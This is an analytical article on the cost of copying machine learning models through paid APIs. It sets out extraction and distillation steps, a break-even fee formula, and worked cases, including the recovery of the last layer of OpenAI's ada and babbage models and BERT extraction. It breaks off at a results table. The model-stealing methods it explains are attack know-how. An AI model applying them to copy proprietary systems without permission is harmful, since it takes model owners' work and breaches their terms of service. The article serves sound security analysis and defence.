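# What it costs to copy a machine learning model through its API: labels, data and query fees

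## How a model is copied through its API

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine learning model from its answers to queries, without access to its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Companies that sell the use of a model normally keep its parameters on their own servers. A customer's software sends inputs and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), and the company charges for each call. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this pay-per-query arrangement as typical of cloud machine learning services, and notes that the APIs reveal neither a model's architecture (the layout of its computations) nor its parameters. But a customer who saves each input with its answer collects examples that can be used to train another model.

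*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is an early account of model copying on commercial services. The attacker trains one model, the copy, on the outputs of another, the victim. Researchers also call the victim a target, and the copy a substitute, surrogate, student or knockoff.

### One extraction, step by step

One example of a model that can be copied is a small image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers usually test copying methods on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, deer and trucks. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, and 38 of them used CIFAR-10.

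In *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the owner of the victim model collects images for the task, has experts annotate them, trains a model, keeps the version that does best on a held-out test set (images set aside from training), and puts it behind an API. The attacker knows nothing about the training images or the architecture. In the paper's version of the attack, the attacker also doesn't know what the classes stand for.

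**Gathering inputs.** The attacker first needs pictures to send. In-distribution data are similar to the inputs the victim model was trained on and is used for, which here are small photographs of the same ten kinds of thing. Out-of-distribution data are any other inputs, such as house numbers, holiday pictures or random pixels. In data-free extraction, the attacker generates inputs instead of collecting real ones.

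The line between these categories is blurry. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) say in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that they use the terms loosely, as the field does. Oliynyk and colleagues add a middle category for data with the same subject but from another source, such as cats and trucks from a different photo collection. They also describe a common experimental design in which half of a dataset trains the victim and the attacker gets the other half. The victim was not trained on the attacker's images, but they come from the same collection effort, and Oliynyk and colleagues class them with the victim's original data. A claim that extraction is cheap is worth checking for this design, because it gives the attacker free data that a real attacker might have to pay for.

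The attacker sends inputs to the API and records the answers. Each call is a query, and each answer serves as the label for its input when the attacker trains the copy. A hard label gives only the chosen class, such as "cat". A soft label gives the probability of every class. With ten classes, it might give 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog, 0.05 for deer and almost zero for the other seven. The service determines which kind of label the attacker gets.

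The number of calls can exceed the number of distinct inputs. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), one attacker sends each image five times and keeps the most frequent answer, because a spiking network's answer to the same image can vary randomly. The attacker's query budget (the total number of calls, including repeats) is 102,400, but its data budget (the number of distinct inputs) is at most 20,480. Fees depend on the query budget, while the cost of finding images depends on the data budget.

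**Training the copy.** The attacker now has a set of input-label pairs and picks an architecture, which need not be the victim's. Orekondy and colleagues start from a network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, so the copy does not have to learn from nothing what edges and textures look like. Training then adjusts the copy's parameters to make a loss as small as possible. For one image the usual loss is the cross-entropy,

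$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability in the label for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the copy's own probability for it. With the hard label "cat", $p$ is 1 for cat and 0 for everything else, so the sum shrinks to $-\log q_{\text{cat}}$ and training pushes the copy towards complete certainty. With the soft label above, the loss is smallest when the copy also gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The copy has then learned something more, namely that this particular cat looks a fair amount like a dog. How much that extra information is worth to an attacker is an empirical matter.

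Finally, the attacker tests the copy on labelled images held out from training and counts how often it is right. Orekondy and colleagues report the result both as an accuracy and as a fraction of the victim's accuracy. The two are easy to confuse. If the copy gets 81% of the images right and the victim gets 90%, the copy's accuracy is 81% and its relative accuracy is 0.90 (81 ÷ 90).

Researchers normally test a copy on the held-out images of the victim model's owner. A real attacker does not have those images and would need other trustworthy labels, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand, to find out whether the copy is any good. Published query counts tend to leave out this evaluation. The spiking-network paper, for instance, excludes the queries used to evaluate a finished copy from the attacker's budget, which is reasonable for comparing attacks but slightly understates the cost.

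*Caliber* (2026), a paper on controlling the cost of extraction from APIs that return scores, still assumes this basic procedure. Its attacker has an ordinary subscription, collects pairs of inputs and scores, and trains a copy on them.

### Three aims

"Copy" has meant several things so far, and they do not cost the same. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) argue in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* that one should start with why somebody wants the model. Someone motivated by theft wants to stop paying for the API or to make money from the copy, and needs a model that does the job well. If the motive is reconnaissance, the attacker wants to attack the original later, for example by using the copy to find altered images that the original will misclassify, so the copy has to behave like the original, including its mistakes.

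Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, turn the distinction into definitions. Write $O$ for the victim, $\hat{O}$ for the copy, and $y$ for the true class of an input $x$. An attacker who wants task accuracy maximises

$$\Pr[\hat{O}(x) = y],$$

the chance that the copy is right on inputs from the task. An attacker who wants fidelity maximises

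$$\Pr[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)],$$

the chance that the copy and the victim give the same class, over whatever inputs the attacker cares about. If the two agree on every possible input, sensible or not, the copy is functionally equivalent to the victim.

A copy can be as accurate as the victim model without making the same predictions. Suppose the victim gets 90 of 100 test images right, and the copy also gets 90 right but fails on a different ten. They disagree on twenty images, so the copy's fidelity is 80%. A copy with perfect fidelity would repeat the victim's ten errors, and correcting some of them would raise its accuracy but lower its fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues consider task accuracy the easiest of the aims because the copy does not have to match the victim's mistakes.

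Recovering the exact parameters is a different kind of exercise. For a simple enough model it is algebra. Logistic regression, a standard two-class model, computes a probability $p$ from $d$ input numbers by

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta,$$

with $d$ weights $w$ and one constant $\beta$. If the API returns $p$, each query yields one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues point out that $d+1$ random queries therefore suffice, with high probability, to solve for all of them. The attacker needs no photographs or customer records for this, and no training run either.

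Neural networks are harder to copy exactly. Jagielski and colleagues show that input-output behaviour cannot even identify the parameters of the common type built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights and the constant going into one unit, and halving the weights coming out of it, leaves every answer of the network unchanged. An attacker can at best recover a network that behaves identically, and in the worst case even that is infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width $3k$ whose extraction takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. For ordinary 8-bit pixels $p$ is 256, so with $k = 10$ the count is about $10^{24}$. Real networks may be easier to extract than these, but training on the victim's answers will not produce an exact match.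 Jagielski and Papernot note that even an owner who runs the same training program twice on the same data gets two different models, because of random starting values, the random order of the data and small irregularities in the hardware. Attackers who want functional equivalence have to probe for the weights directly, with specially chosen inputs.

The aims also differ in who can supply the labels, which matters at least as much for costs as the number of queries. An attacker who wants fidelity has to get labels from the victim model, because the copy must reproduce that model's outputs. An attacker who wants accuracy needs correct labels for the images, which can come from the victim, a person or another model. It makes sense to ask whether the API is the cheapest source of labels only when the aim is accuracy, and the costs discussed from here on are mainly those of matching the victim's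 accuracy.

### Distillation is the same procedure

Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. It was an ordinary engineering technique before anyone described it as an attack. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton and colleagues developed the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), arguing that soft labels carry information that a single hard label cannot.

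Distillation often softens the teacher's probabilities before training the student, by raising each to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a number called the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to 1. At $T = 2$, the label of cat 0.70, dog 0.25 and deer 0.05 becomes roughly 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the less likely classes weigh more in training. An attacker who has recorded the full probabilities can apply the same formula to them afterwards. Ordinary distillation differs from extraction mostly in what the person doing it knows and owns. Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as the special case of their set-up in which the attacker knows the task, the data and the victim model's internals. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that a distillation method can be used for extraction if it uses only the teacher's outputs and trains the student after the teacher is finished.

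The steps are the same for a language model, but the input is a prompt and the label is the full written response, which may run to pages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the common method, which is to query the teacher with problems from some domain and then fine-tune the student on the responses. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, in this case so that it learns to produce similar responses. Text alone corresponds to a hard label because it contains the words the teacher produced but not the probabilities of the alternatives. A response can also include a reasoning trace, the intermediate working that a language model writes before its answer. The trace is valuable for training, and Google typically shows users only a summary of it.

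Copying a model through its API is legitimate if its owner permits it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that the leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Google sells distillation as a cloud service, but distilling its Gemini models without permission breaches the terms of service. In February 2026, both companies used the phrase "distillation attacks" for unauthorised campaigns against their models. The method and the fees are the same with or without permission, but an unauthorised copier also risks being caught.

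### The bill and the saving

Anyone extracting a model therefore has to collect, buy or generate inputs, pay the query fees, and pay to train the copy. They also risk detection, which can mean closed accounts, wasted work or legal action. Jagielski and Papernot point out that every label takes a query, and that every query may add to the fees and to the chance that the provider notices. This is why research on extraction puts so much weight on using few queries. Queries are still only part of the expense, and Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that pricing them at actual API rates gives a lower bound on the total cost.

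In return for these costs, the attacker hopes to avoid some of the work of developing a model. Shafran and colleagues divide the cost of development into data collection, labelling and training, and report that researchers commonly claim or assume that copying saves on the first two. Jagielski and Papernot describe an attacker who already has a large stock of unlabelled data and saves only on labelling, "usually an expensive step". Savings on training are less likely, since the attacker has to train a model too. However, Jagielski and colleagues note that searching for a good architecture and good settings often costs more than the final training run, and an attacker can skip that search to the extent that a standard architecture will do.

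Whether copying saves money also depends on what it is compared with. Tramèr and colleagues compare it with remaining a customer. They argue that extraction undermines a pay-per-query business if the attacker spends less on it than on the fees for normal use. That is a fair test of the damage to the provider, but a heavy user might easily spend less on extraction than on fees and still have done better to buy labels elsewhere and train a model without the API. Showing that copying was worthwhile requires a break-even calculation, which compares its full cost with that of the cheapest other way to get an equally good model.

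The question to test is whether the attacker saves on both data and labels, on only one of them, or on neither. To save on both, the attacker must be able to use cheap unrelated or generated inputs, and the copy must learn enough about the real task from the victim's answers before the query fees grow too large. If the attacker needs in-distribution data, they must pay to collect it and can save at most on labels. Shafran and colleagues call a victim in that position a labelling oracle, meaning that it gives the attacker nothing beyond labels available elsewhere. Even the saving on labels disappears if another source sells them for less than the API does.

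## The break-even calculation

Shafran and colleagues calculate the cost of a training set as the number of data points multiplied by the cost of collecting and labelling each one. They use the same formula for the attacker and the defender, who owns the victim model. If $a$ is the cost of collecting one input, $l$ is the price of a label from a person or a labelling service, and $f$ is the API's fee per call, then a defender with $N$ points pays $N(a + l)$, and an attacker who makes one call for each of $D$ points pays $D(a + f)$.

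This has no place for repeated calls, training or the risk of detection. Adding them gives

$$C_{\text{copy}} = aD + fQ + T + R,$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct inputs, $Q$ the number of calls, $T$ the cost of training and $R$ the expected loss from detection (the chance that the provider catches the attacker, times what that would cost). The alternative is to build an equally good model from $N$ inputs without querying the victim:

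$$C_{\text{alt}} = (a + l)N + T.$$

$R$ is the hardest of these terms to estimate, and it is easy to count part of it twice. Fees the attacker paid before the provider closed the account are already in $fQ$, so $R$ should include only extra losses, such as legal costs or the cost of starting again elsewhere. $R$ also grows with $Q$.

### Separate budgets for inputs and calls

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) introduced the distinction between the data budget $D$ and the query budget $Q$ in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* to state clearly how strong an attacker a defence can withstand. They point out that earlier work on copying language models used a single number for both and assumed that the attacker sends each prompt exactly once.

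The calculation needs both $Q$ and $D$ because the two costs scale differently. Sending a prompt the attacker already has a second time adds one more query fee. A new prompt must first be found or written, and Libon and colleagues argue that good prompts are costly to produce at scale, so an attacker can't acquire more on demand. Money, quotas and monitoring by the provider limit $Q$, while the difficulty of finding suitable inputs limits $D$.

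Their experiments use 5,231 school-level maths problems, with query budgets of one to four times that number. Suppose, for illustration, that a new problem costs $1 to write and a call costs 1 cent. Sending every problem once then costs $5,231 for the problems and about $52 for the calls. Quadrupling the calls adds about $157, while doubling the number of problems, with one call each, adds about $5,283. At these prices, an attacker would rather resend a problem whenever the answer looks wrong than pay for new ones.

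The comparison reverses for an attacker with free inputs, and data-free extraction is the extreme case. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network, the generator, to produce images on which the victim and the copy disagree. Here $a$ is close to zero, but improving the generator also takes calls. In the paper's standard set-up, two of every seven calls go towards adjusting the generator and five towards training the copy, so 71% of the fees buy training examples. A more careful adjustment, which tests ten random changes to an image instead of one, would reduce that share to 31%.

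### Deriving the break-even fee

Setting the two costs equal and solving for $f$ gives the fee at which copying and the alternative cost the same:

$$f^* = \frac{(a + l)N - aD - R}{Q}.$$

Copying is cheaper when the actual fee is below $f^*$. If the numerator is negative, copying is more expensive even when the API is free.

An important special case is the attacker who would use the same inputs on either route. Then $D = N$, the input costs cancel along with the training costs, and copying pays only if

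$$fQ + R < lN.$$

With one call per input, $Q = N$ and the condition becomes $f < l - R/N$. Copying then saves money only if the fee for a call is below the price of a label minus a small allowance for risk. The costs of the photographs and the training don't affect the comparison, because the attacker pays them either way.

If labels cost 4 cents each, labelling 50,000 images costs $2,000. Subtracting an expected detection loss of $500 leaves $1,500 for query fees, so the break-even fee is 3 cents per call. Making two calls per image would halve it to 1.5 cents. The attacker on the spiking network sends each image five times, so a call has to cost less than a fifth of a label, even before accounting for detection.

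The same case also shows the most that copying could save. Suppose the 50,000 images cost 10 cents each to collect and training costs $1,000. Building the model without copying then costs $8,000: $5,000 for images, $2,000 for labels and $1,000 for training. A free API with no risk attached would save the $2,000 for labels, or 25%. A 90% saving on such a model would also require cheaper inputs, fewer inputs or cheaper training, and anyone who claims that saving should state which.

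The cancellation of $T$ is only an approximation. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), extracting a traffic-sign classifier with 5,000 images saved about 13% of the time needed to train one from scratch on the full dataset, but computing the query images took longer than training a model. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, timed several attacks on the same graphics card. The data-free attack of Truong and colleagues ran about five times as long as one that sent public photographs, and another attack with a generator ran about ten times as long. Where the routes differ this much, each needs its own terms:

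$$f^* = \frac{(a_{\text{alt}} + l)N + T_{\text{alt}} - a_{\text{copy}}D - T_{\text{copy}} - R}{Q}.$$

Libon and colleagues treat all local computation as free. That makes sense for judging a defence, since the provider can't control what happens on the attacker's machines. But in a break-even calculation, this assumption can hide a difference in computing costs between the two routes.

### The CIFAR-10 example

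Shafran and colleagues apply their cost model to CIFAR-10. At Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, labels for all 60,000 images cost $2,400. Dividing this by the number of calls in an attack gives a break-even fee. For an attack that needs 20 million calls, the number that Truong and colleagues used, it is $0.00012 per call, or 12 cents per thousand. For an attacker with 3,000 real images it is 80 cents per call. (In the first case they name Google as the labelling service but use Amazon's total. Google's was $2,000, which would give $0.0001.)

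On these figures, an attacker with a few thousand real photographs could pay almost any plausible fee and still spend less than $2,400, but the copy would be less accurate than the victim. The $2,400 bought labels for the full dataset, while the attacker's copy is trained on a twentieth as many images, so the 80 cents is not a like-for-like comparison. Even with a tenth of the data, the copies Shafran and colleagues trained stayed below the victim's accuracy of 95.54%.

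The fair comparison is with another way to get a model as good as this weaker copy, such as labeling the same 3,000 images by hand. Shafran and colleagues found that labels from the victim train a copy no better than true labels do, so the two models should be about equally accurate. The hand labels cost $120, so the break-even fee is $120 divided by 3,000, or 4 cents per query. This is again the price of one label, and a twentieth of the published figure.

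The estimate for 20 million calls has a similar flaw, but correcting it makes copying look even worse. With that budget, Truong and colleagues made a copy that classified 88.1% of test images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the victim. Another 10 million calls raised the copy's accuracy only to 89.9%. Someone content with 88% would not need to label 60,000 images. If 10,000 were enough (an invented number), the labels would cost $400 and the break-even fee would fall to $0.00002 per call.

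The data-free attack could be worthwhile if inputs are expensive. Its attacker pays nothing for images, whereas the alternative requires paying $a + l$ for each one. At $0.50 per thousand calls, which was Google's minimum price for access to a customer's model in 2016 according to Tramèr and colleagues, 20 million calls cost $10,000. Spread over 60,000 images, that is about 16.7 cents each. If labels cost 4 cents, the attack breaks even when an image costs about 12.7 cents to collect, ignoring the gap in accuracy and the longer training. Snapshots of cats wouldn't cost that much, but medical scans could. This calculation doesn't show whether such an attack would still work on scans.

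Real photographs can also be cheap inputs. Zhu and colleagues accept that the savings from extraction had been exaggerated, and try to make it cheaper. They query a CIFAR-10 victim with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, most of them from classes whose names are close in meaning to the ten target classes. The copy reaches 94.37% accuracy, nearly equal to the victim's 94.97%. If the photographs are free, labels worth $2,400 put the break-even fee at 2.4 cents per query, 200 times the figure for 20 million calls. If a builder would also have to pay 2 cents to collect each of 60,000 images, the alternative to copying costs $3,600 and the break-even fee rises to 3.6 cents.

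This changes the threshold a lot and shows that the 20 million calls were specific to one method, not to data-free extraction in general. It also depends on a public collection that happens to suit the task. ImageNet is already labeled and contains plenty of dogs and trucks, so a builder might get many of the labels they need for free. The best alternative would then be far cheaper than $2,400, and a threshold of 2.4 cents would be too high.

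### Choosing the best alternative

Both corrections to the CIFAR-10 figures follow from one rule: the cost of copying should be compared with the cost of the cheapest alternative now open to the attacker, at equal accuracy. The model owner's past spending is a poor substitute for the second figure because the attacker would not face the same costs. The owner may have bought labels when they cost more, or paid for experiments that led nowhere, which inflates the apparent saving from copying. Using the owner's spending can also understate the saving. A hospital that trains a model on scans from its ordinary work has paid very little for the data, but an outsider might be unable to buy similar scans at any price.

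Libon and colleagues apply the same principle when they recommend setting an attacker's budgets by what the attacker could afford "relative to their next-best alternative". Their example is training a comparable model from scratch, but there are usually other alternatives: a different model may supply the labels, a labelled dataset may already exist, or someone may have published a model that is good enough to use as it is. For CIFAR-10 the best alternative is free, since the images come with their labels. The worked example therefore makes sense only if CIFAR-10 stands in for a private task with no labelled dataset to download.

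When an attacker has no other way to get the model, the most they would pay to copy it is what having it is worth to them, because they can always do without it.

Remaining a customer, the alternative that Tramèr and colleagues considered, has unusual arithmetic. Suppose that a customer expects to need $V$ predictions, and that running a copy costs $s$ per prediction. Staying costs $fV$, so copying pays if

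$$aD + T + R + sV < f(V - Q).$$

Copying saves the fee on every call it avoids, so a higher fee makes copying more attractive to anyone who needs more predictions than the extraction takes. Tramèr and colleagues used 4,013 calls to reproduce a decision tree they had trained in their own BigML account. BigML charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand predictions, depending on the subscription, so those calls would have cost between 40 cents and $20, and a million predictions between $100 and $5,000. Multiplying the fee by ten would multiply both the extraction bill and the saving by ten.

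Raising the API fee can deter an attacker who could buy labels elsewhere, but it also gives a heavy user more reason to copy. Readers therefore can't draw a conclusion about prices from a cost estimate without knowing which of these attackers it applies to. An attacker who could either keep paying the API fees or train a model independently should compare copying with the cheaper of the two. A heavy user who could save $4,000 by copying, but $4,500 by labelling data and training independently, has no financial reason to copy.

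### Errors in published cost claims

Unequal accuracy is the easiest error to find. A reader can check for it by comparing the accuracy of the victim and the copy on the same test set. Oliynyk and colleagues remark that a copy's accuracy means little unless the victim's is given too. A ratio of the two can still make the attack look more successful than it is. Truong and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 copy has 0.92 times the victim's accuracy, but the copy gets 11.9% of the images wrong and the victim 4.5%, so the copy makes about 2.6 times as many errors. If a cost claim compares the copy with a model as accurate as the victim, the claim needs evidence that the copy is that accurate too. Otherwise, the comparison should be with a model only as accurate as the copy.

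Both models also need the same quality of training. Zhu and colleagues compared two extraction methods, each sending 50,000 in-distribution images to the API. For the same fees, the older method, from Orekondy and colleagues, produced a copy with 91.56% accuracy, while theirs produced one with 95.48%, slightly better than the victim. Much of the gain came from how they trained the copy. A builder with hand-labelled images could use at least some of the same techniques, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole improvement to the API.

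The same problem arises when a copy starts from an already trained network, as in the attack of Orekondy and colleagues. Someone building a model without copying can download such weights just as easily. If a paper compares such a copy with a victim trained from scratch, part of the apparent saving comes from the pre-trained weights. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 29 don't say what weights the copy started from. Of the 18 that do, nine used pre-trained weights in at least some experiments.

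Cost estimates that assume free data are usually just the number of calls times the fee. In a common design, the attacker gets half of the victim's dataset, so the collection cost $a$ is zero for the attacker but often still counted for the owner. Estimates should use the same $a$ for both, in which case it generally cancels out and the attacker can save only on labels. Truong and colleagues, who were arguing for a data-free method, wrote that extraction with a good substitute dataset might cost nearly as much as training from scratch.

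Failed attempts are harder to detect because a paper normally reports the run that worked. Truong and colleagues say that their query counts leave out the search for good settings, and that preliminary experiments suggest the result is sensitive to those settings. The cost of repeated attempts depends on the method. An attacker with a fixed set of photographs can save the victim's answers and train on them repeatedly without further calls. In a data-free attack, the generator keeps adapting to the copy, so a new run with other settings mostly needs new calls. Three runs of 20 million calls each would reduce the break-even fee from $0.00012 to $0.00004.

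If a run succeeds with probability $p$ and each failure means starting again, the attacker should expect to pay for $1/p$ runs. Published success rates may be optimistic. When Zhu and colleagues ran the method of Truong and colleagues with the same 20 million calls, the copy reached only about 41% against one CIFAR-10 victim and 31% against another. Truong and colleagues had earlier tried to reproduce a competing data-free attack and got 45.6%, well below what its inventors had reported. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these reruns probably understate what the methods can do. But an attacker who didn't invent the method is in much the same position as those researchers. A reader can check whether anyone outside the original team has reproduced the result, and whether the budget covers more than one run.

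Calls used to check the copy also belong in $Q$. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting any validation set that the victim model labels, and a paper that follows this advice will normally mention it where it defines the budget. They also caution that a query budget may be only the maximum the researchers allowed themselves. An attack can level off long before it reaches that limit, in which case the budget overstates the fees. A plot of accuracy against the number of calls shows whether this happened.

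Oliynyk and colleagues note that papers reporting the fees paid to a real API leave out the cost of training the copy and of finding an architecture and settings for it, so the reported figures cover only the query fees, $fQ$. This omission doesn't affect the comparison if the alternative would need the same work, but it matters if the copy takes much longer to train than an ordinary model, which reported running times and hardware can indicate. They regard the price of creating a model from scratch as an open question, so any estimate of the full alternative will be rough. If both routes use the same inputs and training, the comparison doesn't require that price. It needs only the fee, the number of calls per input, the price of a label and some allowance for detection.

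## Query fees: the price of a call and the number of calls

The query fees in the break-even calculation are $fQ$, where $f$ is the price of a call and $Q$ is the number of calls. Anyone can look up $f$ on a price list. The number of calls depends on what kind of model the attacker wants and how good the copy has to be, and it ranges from a few dozen to several hundred million in the attacks below.

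### The price of a call

Services that host small predictive models have often charged a flat price per prediction. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) lists prices of $0.0001 for Amazon and $0.0005 for Microsoft, so 50,000 predictions would cost $5 from Amazon and $25 from Microsoft. Google charged 5.6 cents an hour for each machine running the model, so the price per call depended on how many calls the machine handled in an hour. At one call a second, each call would cost about 0.0016 cents.

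Text services tend to charge by length. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues estimated their fees from Google's Natural Language API, counting every 1,000 characters of input as a separate unit. At that rate, a 1,500-character passage costs as much as two short sentences sent separately.

Large language models usually have two prices, one for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the customer sends and a higher one for the tokens that the model generates. If a call has $n_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $n_{\text{out}}$ output tokens, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token, the fee is

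$$f = n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These are round numbers for illustration, and a real estimate should use the provider's current price list. With a prompt of 200 tokens, the bill depends almost entirely on what the attacker asks for:

| Answer | Output tokens | Fee per call | 10,000 calls | 10,000 calls at half price |
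|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class name | 5 | $0.000675 | $6.75 | $3.38 |
| A written answer | 800 | $0.0126 | $126 | $63 |
| An answer with long reasoning | 8,000 | $0.1206 | $1,206 | $603 |

Output makes up 95% of the fee for the written answer, so a shorter prompt would save very little. For the class name, most of the fee is for input, so adding to the prompt can raise it sharply. Including 14 examples of 100 tokens each, one for every class of a 14-class task, would raise the cost of 10,000 class names from $6.75 to $48.75. If the provider bills hidden reasoning as output, even a one-word answer can cost as much as the bottom row.

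Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, points out that a language model has to generate its output token by token even when the answer is a single class. On four standard classification tasks, small models trained for the task did about as well as prompted language models, or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. A heavy user who pays for language model calls to classify text could therefore save nearly the whole fee on each call by running a small copy instead.

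The last column of the table assumes that the provider halves its prices for batch jobs, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. An attacker can get this discount only by having all the inputs ready. The discount isn't available for some of the methods that use the fewest calls, because the attacker needs one answer before choosing the next input.

### Models with few unknowns

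For the simplest models, $Q$ follows from the number of unknown parameters. For logistic regression with $d$ inputs, that means $d+1$ calls.

Suppose a logistic regression model has two inputs, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a constant $\beta$. The attacker sends $(0, 0)$ and gets back a probability of 0.6225. The log-odds, $\log(0.6225/0.3775)$, are 0.5, and because both inputs were zero, $\beta = 0.5$. The input $(1, 0)$ returns 0.9241, whose log-odds are 2.5, so $w_1 = 2.5 - 0.5 = 2$. The input $(0, 1)$ returns 0.3775, whose log-odds are $-0.5$, so $w_2 = -0.5 - 0.5 = -1$. The attacker now has the complete model after three calls. Three would still be enough if the owner had trained the model on ten million records, because the calculation doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

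Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions from a range of public datasets this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, 113 queries would have cost less than 6 cents. Models with more classes have more unknown parameters. A five-class model with 105 inputs has 530, and 530 queries recovered it perfectly. Because each answer contains five probabilities, 265 queries were enough to produce a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

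"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" tests its attack on a small neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters. Because the network's equations aren't linear, the attacker has to find a solution by gradual adjustment, which takes some extra data. One query for every two parameters gave 98.2% agreement with the original, and five queries per parameter gave 99.96%. At one query per parameter and $0.0001 per query, copying a network with 100 million parameters would cost $10,000, and the method might not work at that size.

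Their attacks on four models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service took between 278 and 1,485 queries each, which cost between 3 and 15 cents at $0.0001 per prediction. The cheapest attack was on a model with two input numbers, for which the formula suggests three queries. It took 278 because Amazon had divided each input's range into bins and given each bin its own weight, so the attackers first had to find where the bins began and ended. A parameter count therefore has to refer to the model as the service runs it, after any such processing.

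All of this relies on the API returning probabilities. With class names alone, an older method that searches for the boundary between the two classes took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as solving equations. A third method, which repeatedly retrains a copy and queries the inputs that the copy classifies with the least confidence, took 827 queries to reach more than 99% agreement with the original model. At Amazon's price, solving equations cost less than half a cent, the retraining method about 8 cents and the boundary search about 20 cents. Withholding probabilities multiplied the fee, but it was still so low that it would hardly have deterred anyone.

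### One layer of a production language model

Equation-solving can also recover a small part of a much larger model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's language models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The last layer is a matrix that turns a list of $h$ internal numbers into one score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

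Whatever the prompt, every list of $l$ scores is a combination of the same $h$ patterns, and $h$ is much smaller than $l$. Once the attacker has collected more than $h$ complete lists, each new one is a mixture of earlier ones. The attacker can count the independent lists to find $h$, the width of the model, and use a standard matrix decomposition to recover the layer itself, except for an unknown mixing of its $h$ columns.

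No API returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could combine the two features to learn four new scores per call, so the number of calls is roughly $hl/4$. Ada's width turned out to be 1,024, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the formula gives 12.8 million calls. Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 20 million.

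Twenty million calls cost $10,000 in the CIFAR-10 example but at most $4 with ada, because ada was a cheap model and each call contained only a few tokens. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to the bill unless their contents are also known. Even very short calls have a minimum size. On one version of GPT-3.5, the service added about seven tokens to every request, so a two-token call became nine tokens long.

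Fees rise steeply with the size and price of the model. Finding only the width cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, but $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, Carlini and colleagues didn't extract the full layer of those two, but they estimate by extrapolation that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000. They count an attack's duration separately from its fees because providers limit how many calls a customer can make in a given time. The GPT-3.5 estimates allow for up to 400 million calls, which would take about four weeks at a hypothetical limit of 10,000 a minute.

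OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers informed them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't specify the changes. Its suggestions include removing the option to adjust scores, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for log-probabilities. The attack was ten times cheaper with both features than without log-probabilities, so its price depended heavily on an API feature that most customers probably never used. The published figures apply to the APIs as they were before the changes.

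The $2,000 covers one layer of GPT-3.5, not the whole model. That layer can't answer questions on its own, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to the layers beneath it. They recovered exact information about the model, but that information wouldn't help an attacker who wants to stop paying for the API.

### Copies trained on answers

An attacker who wants a working copy of a large network has to train one, and no formula gives the number of calls this takes. The only way to find it is to run the attack at several query budgets and measure the result. Krishna and colleagues did this for four language tasks. For each task, the victim was a version of BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of text and released publicly, with further training on that task. The attacker also started from the public BERT and used simple rules to turn sentences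 or paragraphs from Wikipedia into queries of the form each task required.

The tasks were judging whether a sentence is positive (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD) and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). A budget of 1× is one query for each example in the victim's training set. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD, where they measure the overlap with the right answer.

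| Task | Calls at 1× | Estimated fee at 1× | 0.1× | 0.2× | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× | Victim |
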